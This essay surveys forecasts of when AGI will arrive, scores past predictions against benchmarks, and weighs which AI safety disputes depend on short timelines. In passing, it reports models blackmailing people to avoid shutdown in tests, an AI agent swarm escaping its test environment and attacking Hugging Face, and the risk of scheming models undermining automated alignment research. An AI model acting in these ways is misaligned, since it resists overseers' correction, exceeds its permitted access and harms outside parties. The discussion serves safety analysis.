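AI Impacts assigned the question wordings at random, so the four groups of respondents should have held similar views. Yet their answers imply chances of complete automation within twenty years that range from 2 to 50 per cent. Other answers are also inconsistent. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, notes that the median respondent gave only a 10 per cent chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2043. The median respondent in another group gave three times that chance to machines doing every task by then, which would include an AI researcher's job.

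Adamczewski treats the questions about tasks and occupations as two descriptions of one event and combines the answers. In the combined results, the median researcher gives full automation a 20 per cent chance by 2048, a 50 per cent chance by 2073 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. Respondents disagreed widely, and the middle half gave probabilities from 1 to 60 per cent for 2048. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that combining the questions improves on reporting them separately. One reason for doubt is that respondents had to name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated before giving a date for all occupations, which probably made them think of jobs that are hard to automate.

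The date for tasks has had more publicity than the other date. Adamczewski checked twenty articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven reported at least one of the dates, six of them giving only the date for tasks. Seven articles are a small sample, but a reader who has seen only "2047" will think machine learning researchers' views are closer to those of the safety field than their full answers suggest.

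The survey provides less evidence about transformative AI. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that technological progress would speed up dramatically after HLMI, and the median answers were 20 per cent within two years and 80 per cent within thirty. Many respondents evidently did not expect civilisation to change as soon as machines could do everything. But AI could double the pace of science long before it could do every human task, so transformative AI could arrive either before or after HLMI.

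AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 and described the results as "coming soon", but it does not appear to have published them. The 2023 figures are therefore best read as a record of what researchers thought at the time.

### National security professionals

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a survey of 111 US practitioners and experts, conducted between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Nearly half had worked in the defence department, about a third in the White House or its agencies, and a fifth in the intelligence services. The median respondent's best guess was that AGI would arrive by 2032, and the median date for 90 per cent confidence was 2040.

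That second figure is surprising. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecasts are among the earliest of any well-known safety researcher, gave a 10 per cent chance at the start of 2026 to dates after 2050, while the typical security professional gave only 10 per cent to all dates after 2040. They may have had different milestones in mind, since the institute's summary does not define AGI, and a respondent with a modest standard could reasonably be more confident. Or these respondents, who do not forecast for a living, may have underestimated how late AGI could arrive.

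*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) collects remarks from the launch. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who directs the institute's AI security policy work, said most respondents expect "AGI-like systems within a few very short years", which matches the survey's dates. She also said respondents were very confident that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The published findings are weaker, with 33 per cent expecting AI to escape human control irrecoverably in that time.

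This group is outside the AI safety field, but it does not represent the security services as a whole, since 93 per cent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, supported the project as a partner. The timing may also have affected the answers, because the survey opened just after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Even so, the respondents have no obvious professional stake in an early date for AGI, and Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute said that her own organisation had found such people very hard to reach.

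### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts, and its combined forecasts have a good record on near-term political and economic events. Its main AGI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, opened in August 2020. Around mid-2026, about 1,900 forecasters had a combined median of November 2030, with a 25 per cent chance by March 2028 and a 75 per cent chance by October 2036.

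According to 80,000 Hours, the Metaculus median was about fifty years away in 2020. It fell to about 2031 by early 2025, rose to 2033 by February 2026, and has since dropped to 2030. Because the forecast can shift by more than two years within months, it is a poor basis for comparing groups unless the dates match. The Summit leaders gave their median of 2033 in February 2026, when the Metaculus median was also 2033.

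The definition requires a single system to pass four tests, including one of general robotic ability. 80,000 Hours considers this both too strict and too lax. Robots lag behind software, so an AI could do most remote jobs and still fail. But a system could also pass without being able to pursue a long project or produce a new scientific idea, both of which matter more for transformative AI.

Metaculus forecasts are also not always consistent with each other. Forecasters there expect a "weakly general" AI in September 2027 and superintelligence about 28 months later, around January 2030, which is ten months before they expect the first "general" AI. Far fewer people answered the superintelligence question, and medians from separate questions need not be consistent. The robotics test for "general" AI may explain the rest of the discrepancy, if forecasters think a superintelligence could exist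 before anyone builds it a capable body.

Metaculus is also less independent of the safety field than it looks. 80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus forecasters are unusually interested in AI, and Bouchard describes the site as heavily used by effective altruists and readers of LessWrong, a forum where many expect AGI soon. Some of the Summit's attendees may well be among the 1,900.

### Comparing the groups

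| Group | Asked | Number | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit on Existential Security leaders | February 2026 | 59 | Machines could do over 90 per cent of 2025 job roles, physical ones included, better and more cheaply than people | 2033 |
| Metaculus forecasters | Mid-2026 | About 1,900 | One system passes four tests, including robotics | November 2030 |
| Institute for Security and Technology respondents | April to July 2026 | 111 | AGI, undefined in the summary | 2032 (best guess) |
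| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters | April to May 2026 | 58 in an earlier wave | Panel agrees that AI beats strong professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2047 if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April to May 2026 | 277 in an earlier wave | As above | 2050 if before 2100; about 2057 overall |
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | October 2023 | 1,714 | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
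| Grace and colleagues, occupations | October 2023 | 774 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

The Summit leaders' median and the overall median of LEAP's experts are about 24 years apart. Survey timing cannot explain this gap, because LEAP's experts answered two months after the Summit leaders, in a spring when Kokotajlo's group and the Metaculus forecasters were both moving their dates earlier. Timing could explain the gap between the Summit leaders and the 2023 survey. That gap would disappear if researchers' HLMI date had moved another thirteen years earlier since 2023, to 2034, but nearly all of it would remain if the date had moved as little as it did between 2016 and 2022.

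The most obvious difference between the definitions makes the gap harder to explain. The Summit's AGI must be able to do physical work and be cheaper than people, while LEAP's does not need to do physical work and may cost five times as much as people. Both of the Summit's conditions should have made its date later than LEAP's, but its date is earlier, so limiting its question to computer jobs would probably widen the gap.

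LEAP's definition is stricter in other respects. The AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, be commercially available, and meet this standard in every non-physical occupation rather than in nine roles out of ten. Requiring every occupation could make forecasts several years later. In the AI Impacts survey, respondents asked for probabilities for 2043 gave a median of 50 per cent to machines being able to do a retail salesperson's job and 2 per cent to their being able to do all jobs. People seem to date the whole milestone by the profession they expect to be automated last. LEAP's definition reduces this effect by excluding physical jobs and a tenth of the tasks in each of the others.

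The Summit's organisers asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%, a wording that produced earlier dates from machine learning researchers. When researchers were asked instead for the chance by a given year, their wait for HLMI doubled. Doubling the Summit leaders' wait of seven years would move their median to 2040, and the middle half of their answers would run from about 2036 to 2046. Even then, about three quarters of them would still accept the short-timelines premise. The wording does little to explain the gap between the Summit and LEAP, because LEAP's dates also appear to come from asking for years.

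Taking five years off LEAP's overall median for slow recognition and another ten for "every occupation" gives 2042, still nine years after the Summit's date. Both allowances are guesses, but generous ones. The remaining gap must come from who the respondents are.

Groups whose members chose to work on AI risk or policy, or forecast AGI as a hobby, give dates in the early 2030s, while groups that organisers recruited for a publication record, professional standing or general forecasting skill give dates near 2050 or later. Superforecasters show the same pattern. In 2022, the 33 superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a median 25 per cent chance of AGI, on the Metaculus definition, by about 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters who follow AI closely, gave about 28 per cent by 2030 on the same definition, according to 80,000 Hours. Interest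 in AI explains only part of that difference, because ChatGPT was released between the two forecasts and Samotsvety had given later dates in 2022.

Critics of the safety field can argue that people who already believe in early AGI choose to think about it, while defenders can argue that people who pay attention to AI learn how fast it is moving. Surveys taken at a single moment cannot distinguish between these explanations. AI Impacts found that respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5 per cent, as the whole sample. A similar breakdown of the forecast dates would show whether attention to the subject goes with shorter timelines among people who were not selected for their interest in it.

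No outside group can settle which date is right, either. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI itself. They add that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about their field. If so, the dates near 2050 are somewhat early.

### Which groups share the premise

The Metaculus forecasters and the national security professionals share the short-timelines premise if AGI, as they understand it, would change civilisation. The Metaculus median is a very short timeline because it falls within five years of the forecast. In February, most of the Summit leaders did not give a timeline that short.

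LEAP's experts and superforecasters do not share the premise on the AGI question. The experts put the chance at about one in three by 2046, and the superforecasters put it at about 40 per cent by 2047. But their forecasts are close enough to even odds for the definition to matter, since the allowances for slow recognition and "every occupation" would bring the experts' median to 2042, which is within twenty years. The machine learning researchers surveyed in 2023 barely reached even odds within twenty years, and did so under only one of the four wordings.

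LEAP's experts, however, accept the older and weaker case for preparing early, which required only a real chance of advanced AI within twenty years. They disagree with the Summit leaders about whether that chance is closer to a third or well above a half. In these surveys, only the machine learning researchers who were asked in 2023 for the probability of machines doing every occupation came close to dismissing the possibility.

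## How the forecasts have fared so far

Nobody can yet score forecasts of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive, because none has come due. But people with shorter and longer timelines have also forecast benchmark scores, company revenues and mathematical results for 2025 and 2026, and many of those forecasts can now be checked. The results partly test whether people who follow AI closely have shorter timelines because they know more. If that is the reason, they should have forecast these nearer events better than outside experts did.

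### The 2025 AI Digest survey

Around the start of 2025, respondents to AI Digest's survey predicted when HLMI would arrive and where several measures of AI progress would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for those measures with the outcomes.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
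| FrontierMath: very hard maths problems | 2 per cent | 40 per cent | 40.7 per cent |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5 per cent | 60 per cent | 72.6 per cent |
| SWE-bench Verified: small repairs to real software | 55 per cent | 88 per cent | 80.9 per cent |
| Cybench: problems from hacking competitions | 35 per cent | 62 per cent | 82 per cent |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
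| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4 per cent | 2 per cent | about 0.6 per cent |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, and those for the other benchmarks were too high in some cases and too low in others. The task was somewhat easier than the starting values suggest. OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score to 24 per cent and the best SWE-bench score to 72 per cent. The organisers added such results to the form several weeks after opening it, so late respondents could start from the higher figures.

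Among the benchmarks, forecasts for Cybench had the largest error. Of the few dozen respondents who explained their forecasts, some focused on how hard the problems were instead of extending the existing trend, and many expected AI companies to withhold high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

Revenue surprised respondents more, and an outdated starting value explains only part of their error. The $4.7 billion on the form used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct starting value gives $19.2 billion, far short of the outcome.

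Participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its own models. They put the chance at 60 per cent for cybersecurity and 65 per cent for autonomy, but only 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because they doubted that models would give much help to people without expertise. OpenAI raised all three. The average squared gap between the forecasts and the outcomes was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50 per cent every time would have scored. Three questions are too few to judge anyone by, but the error on weapons resembles the one on Cybench, in that people who worry about dangerous capabilities underestimated how soon they would appear.

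Epoch AI then split the respondents by timeline. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 had tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest, but they were no more accurate. Respondents with later dates did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance. This is the most direct evidence on whether people with shorter timelines make better forecasts, but it covers a narrow range. Nine in ten participants expected HLMI by 2040, so most of the "later" respondents expected it in the 2030s. The comparison therefore counts against the idea that people with very short timelines forecast better than people whose timelines are a few years longer, but it provides almost no evidence about people who expect HLMI in 2060.

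### Experts and superforecasters

LEAP is the best source for those later dates, and its experts put AGI around the middle of the century. FrontierMath allows the closest comparison. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert in 2025 expected AI to score 75 per cent on it by 2030, and only 23 per cent of experts expected 90 per cent or more. AI reached 94 per cent by September 2026. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast a score of 32 per cent for the end of 2026 and was more bullish than most panellists. So the typical panellist apparently expected a lower score for the end of 2026 than AI Digest's participants had forecast for the end of 2025, though those participants made their forecasts more than six months earlier.

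The panel also underestimated progress in programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports panellists' late-2025 forecasts of the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

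A reader of that report objected that the set held only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. The four best earlier models had solved only one each, but three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 had added only two to the total that AI models could solve. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, and the experts' forecast of 14 per cent amounted to about two problems, so a little luck can look like years of progress. But Todd gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53 per cent, which is hard to attribute to luck.

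The experts' forecast about mathematics was further off. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The median LEAP expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81 per cent, and another quarter put it below 30 per cent.

It happened within about a year. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with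 several checking programs the day after the announcement. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), so Claude's help was substantial regardless of who deserves credit for the proof.

The event's occurrence does not make the 60 per cent forecast wrong, but its timing is a problem. If the chance is the same every year, 60 per cent over fifteen years is about 6 per cent a year (1 − 0.4^(1/15)), so the typical expert would have thought the event very unlikely to happen so soon.

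Machine learning researchers did worse. Todd reports that the median respondent to the AI Impacts survey from December 2024 expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a problem of this kind. But people with short timelines did not foresee such a result either. Todd, who argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, put the chance of it happening by December 2027 at 7 per cent.

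These misses are not fully independent. When models improve faster than expected, scores on most benchmarks rise together, so a cautious forecaster underestimates them all at once. Todd traces many of his own errors to one judgement. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast values halfway between that trend and the slower one before it, but the faster trend continued. If other panellists reasoned the same way, their misses also come from that one judgement, and their forecasts would have been more accurate if progress had slowed in 2025.

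Cautious forecasters were right about some things. Most of them expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd, who expected the same, finds that none has appeared.

### AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his colleagues attached figures and dates to their scenario, so readers can check its predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) compared the first part of the scenario with events and estimated that, overall, reality was moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace.

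That number depends on how the predictions are averaged. The group averaged within categories before combining them, because seven of its fifteen predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated. Weighting all fifteen equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84, so the group's method gave the less flattering result. The result for time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks that AI can do, depends heavily on which forecast is used for comparison. AI's coding time horizon grew at 104 per cent of the pace in a typical run of the group's 2025 model, but at 66 per cent of the pace in the group's published curve, which contained an error.

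Individual predictions missed in both directions. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5 per cent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. Part of the rise from their earlier estimate may be because they had dropped the older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. They count public attention to AI as their biggest error, and the Chinese government has not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario described. The scenario's revenue forecast was much too low. Todd notes that it projected $38 billion a year for the largest AI company by September 2026, when Anthropic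 was earning about $65 billion.

Progress at less than 100 per cent of the scenario's pace does not refute its authors' timelines, because the scenario followed the path they thought most likely and their median forecasts were later.

In November the group concluded that AI progress was ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR study of how much AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic. According to the update, METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. The group converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of its model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

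If the estimate is right, forecasters with some of the shortest published timelines also underestimated the pace of progress, for the second time within a year. They had already shortened their timelines in April 2026, which the AI Futures Project attributed to coding agents improving faster than they expected.

But METR's figure is an estimate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. If the true acceleration is near 1.3, the August model missed by far less. The model was probably wrong, but this has not yet been confirmed.

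### METR's time horizons

Many of these forecasts refer to METR's time horizon, the most widely quoted measure of how fast AI is improving. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long skilled people take to complete it. It then fits a curve to each model's results. In its usual form, the chance of success on a task that takes people a time t is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

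where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is shorter, at h × 4^(−1/β), which is a quarter of h if β is 1. A horizon of ten hours does not mean that the AI works for ten hours, or that it can do any job that takes a person that long. It means that the AI succeeds half the time on tasks like METR's that take people ten hours.

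Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, when METR's data showed a doubling roughly every seven months since 2019 (METR, January 2026). Extending that trend for twenty months would have given about seven hours by November 2026, about a quarter of the 27 hours reported.

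LEAP's panellists forecast the 80 per cent horizon in the spring of 2026, when it was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey had closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, so most of the growth panellists had expected by December took less than three weeks.

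Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421 participants in AI Digest's survey, gave a median forecast in January 2026 of a 24-hour 50 per cent horizon by the end of the year, with a 60 per cent chance of a figure between about 15 and 40 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. November's figure of 27 hours is close to the original median, but METR has changed its tasks in the meantime, so it is hard to tell whether Cotra was right in January or in March.

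Measurements of long horizons are rough. For the model that prompted Cotra's change of mind, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest.

The growth rate is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way. At the current rate, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

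Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor is also harder for AI at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are almost equal in difficulty for AI to tasks that take them 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the earlier growth was in this easier range, but all the growth since March 2025 has been above 30 minutes.

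### From benchmarks to AGI

A person can forecast all of these numbers well and still be wrong by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose median forecast for AGI was around 2031, and Erdil, who argued at the time that it was several decades away. A crucial disagreement between them was over how much benchmark scores show about progress towards AGI.

The point can be put in terms of probability. Let E be the hypothesis that benchmark gains soon lead to automated work, and L the hypothesis that they do so slowly. After a benchmark score s comes in, the odds between them are

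odds(E : L, given s) = odds(E : L) × P(s given E) / P(s given L)

If both hypotheses predict the same scores, the last fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. A correct forecast of FrontierMath scores is therefore no reason to move from Erdil's side to Lifland's. To decide between them, we need to measure something they predict differently, such as how much real work AI does.

The measurements so far are mixed. Patel has suggested that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the AI Digest results largely support this, with the possible exception of revenue, which grew faster than either side expected. Epoch AI also points out that RE-Bench tasks give quick feedback and seldom require an AI to handle several things at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of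 lines of code.

METR's November tests included some less well-defined tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes a test in which models designed new evaluations for METR, whose staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models by rewarding success, which works best where a computer can check the answer, so trends in coding and mathematics may not extend to choosing a research direction.

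The scored forecasts are therefore evidence against expecting AGI late because models will improve slowly, but they barely affect the case for expecting it late because automation will be slow despite high test scores. Anyone whose late date relied on slow model improvement, as the LEAP experts' forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro implied, was wrong about 2025 and 2026 and should probably move the date earlier. AI Digest's participants have shown some skill at forecasting AI capabilities a year ahead, more than the LEAP panel has, but nobody has shown skill at forecasting them ten or twenty years ahead. Nobody seems to have scored the leaders polled at the Summit on Existential Security as a group, and a good record among the field's forecasters is not enough to show that these leaders forecast well.

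In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) tried to measure directly the gap between AI's performance on tests and at work, using data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks that AI completes inside those companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the time horizons implied by the models' benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. The horizons in *AI 2027* are 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

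A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months and both horizons grow at the same rate, AI would handle on real work in mid-2028 what the benchmarks imply it can handle now. A delay of a year and a half would barely change a median forecast of the early 2030s. If the real-work horizon grows more slowly, the delay lengthens every year, and dates like Erdil's become much easier to defend. Naam finds that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than extrapolated, but that is four months of data from one company.

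## Which safety disputes depend on short timelines

Critics charge that an early date frames the field's arguments. We can test this by changing the expected arrival of transformative AI from about 2033 to about 2070 and checking whether both sides of each dispute would still have a case. A dispute depends on short timelines if one side would have to give up its position. It depends on them partly if both sides would keep a serious argument but one would become much stronger relative to the other. It is independent of them if little would change.

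The test changes the date but not how fast AI improves once it can do AI research. Someone can expect little to happen until 2070 and then superintelligence within a year. Some arguments that seem to be about timelines are actually about that last burst of progress. Someone with a median of 2070 might also give the next dozen years a 10% chance, since LEAP's experts have a median of about 2057 and give those years about 20%. Any precaution that a 10% chance can justify is therefore still justified under the test.

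### Relying on AI to do alignment research

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, with the best-known plan for handing alignment research to AI. As Leike explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team planned to build a trustworthy AI that was about as good at alignment research as a person, then use it to work out how to align superintelligence, all within four years.

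Leike, now at Anthropic, restated the case without a deadline in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Leike argues that people only have to build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they trust to do it well, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. They can check the model's work because they know the field. Simple fixes have already worked on current models. After Anthropic added targeted training data, behaviour such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down almost disappeared from its tests. Claude also writes nearly all the research code. Leike concedes that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks with no clear measure of success, but thinks researchers could compensate, for instance by having models replicate their most interesting results many times.

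*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a plan could end in catastrophe even if the AIs doing the research are not secretly working against anyone. Someone eventually has to combine all the research into one estimate of the chance that the next model is scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. People are bad at the judgements this requires, and an AI trained on human approval is left with the mistakes that people fail to notice. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but here the error might be discovered only after a company had deployed the dangerous model.

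In one of their examples, ten papers each give evidence that a new model is safe. For illustration, suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50 per cent and each paper halves the odds. Ten independent papers would reduce the chance to about 0.1 per cent. But if all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence, the chance of scheming is about 5 per cent (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.001). Anyone who treated the papers as independent would underestimate the chance of scheming about fiftyfold.

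Experiments so far have tested only the easier part of the problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), researchers had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 correct known faults, such as deception and flattery, one at a time. They chose these faults partly because benchmarks can measure success, and they distinguish this work from the hard-to-judge tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) similarly argues that much alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, while other parts may be much harder to judge.

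The objection from Bowkis and colleagues would be just as strong if the date were 2070, since it concerns what people can check. In a reply to Carlsmith's essay, one reader suggests that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, because revenue and chip production measure its success while only fallible people can judge alignment. That would be as true in 2070 as in 2033. Leike's plan doesn't depend on the date either, because it starts when an AI reaches a certain ability.

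This dispute depends only partly on short timelines. A later date would remove much of the pressure to rely on the plan. Bowkis and colleagues want a theory good enough to predict how training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones, and with four decades, people could try to develop it before handing anything over. Some pressure would remain because of the final burst of progress. According to *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, safety work has to outpace or restrain the growth of AI capabilities at every stage. If AI made capabilities research ten times faster, unaided safety researchers would fall behind, whichever decade that happened in.

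### Theory or experiments on current models

Some safety researchers work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals and decisions are in any reasoning system. Short timelines seem to make this work pointless, because people could need decades to produce anything usable. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, 2025) argues that the work is still useful because future AIs doing research could use even a hopelessly incomplete theory to decide what to work on. Without one, Nesov argues, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about which directions are promising. Nesov adds that the argument does not require giving long timelines any significant probability.

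Nesov's readers raised several difficulties. Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that somebody must choose to have AI agents pursue the theory, so researchers with unpopular ideas should first work on making them credible to the heads of AI companies. John Wentworth disagreed, expecting that at least one company would keep selling access to nearly its best models, which outsiders could direct as they liked. Lucas Teixeira doubted that outsiders would have enough computing power to keep up. Thane Ruthenis added that if progress accelerates, being 90 days behind the leading company could mean being a generation of models behind.

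The most direct objection came from a commenter named Charbel-Raphaël, who guessed that short timelines make long-term theory ten times less useful. If dangerous AI is months or a few years away, working on theory takes time away from current models and policy. The theory might also be wrong, and passing it on could then entrench bad ideas. If the factor of ten is right and the value of empirical work stays the same, theory would have to be more than ten times as valuable as empirical work under long timelines to be more valuable under short ones.

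Everyone in that exchange was discussing what to do if timelines are short. If timelines ran to 2070, Nesov would not need the argument, because human researchers would have time to develop the theory themselves. Charbel-Raphaël's point about wasted hours would also be much weaker.

Experiments on today's models would also be less useful if the dangerous systems were more than forty years away. Anthropic's Dario Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that current models are a gold mine for learning how to build AI well, whereas studying the models of 2023 for this purpose was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If the systems of 2070 worked on different principles, researchers might learn just as little about them from today's models. But someone who expects companies to reach transformative AI in 2070 by slowly improving present methods would still have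 good reason to study current models.

Critics of theory also make an argument that does not depend on timelines. Before GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to study, and the critics say that the theoretical work of those years achieved very little. If theory fails without something to test it on, another four decades may not help.

The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), where Bowkis and colleagues also work, is trying to make theory less dependent on long timelines. It plans to turn the gaps in current approaches into well-defined problems within existing academic fields, so that specialists can work on many of them at once. This should take fewer years than having a small group work through them in turn. If AI arrived at the later date, both sides would still have some arguments, but the case for theory would be much stronger,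 so this dispute also depends partly on short timelines.

### Slowing AI down

In 2026, proposals to slow AI development began to come from the companies that build it. In late July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). Because companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling its pace, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Fortune (2026) described the wording as careful and slightly vague. Around 4 per cent of the staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI divisions signed, with Anthropic's share by far the highest, so the letter doesn't show what most of their colleagues think.

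By September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Amodei then called for a slowdown for two reasons. AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet, and thought that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that some technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that companies could not ensure safety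 on their own.

Safety researchers disagree about how much time the world needs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he proposed requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lifland replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that countries should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years. The AI Futures Project does not think researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence.

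Lifland also gives the group's estimates for the smaller measures. If the 60 to 90 day waiting period began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, it would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day version, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, would delay it by about four weeks if the company kept to it throughout. Postponing one large training run by six weeks would delay it by two or three days. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, but people would have little reason to argue over such short delays unless they thought the dangerous period was close.

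If transformative AI were due in 2070, neither proposal would be urgent. Amodei's waiting period would have little effect until AI was doing much of the research. Lifland wants many years to solve alignment, and researchers would have more than forty even without a pause. Amodei made a similar argument about 2023, writing that a pause made little sense then because researchers could learn little about alignment from the models of the time.

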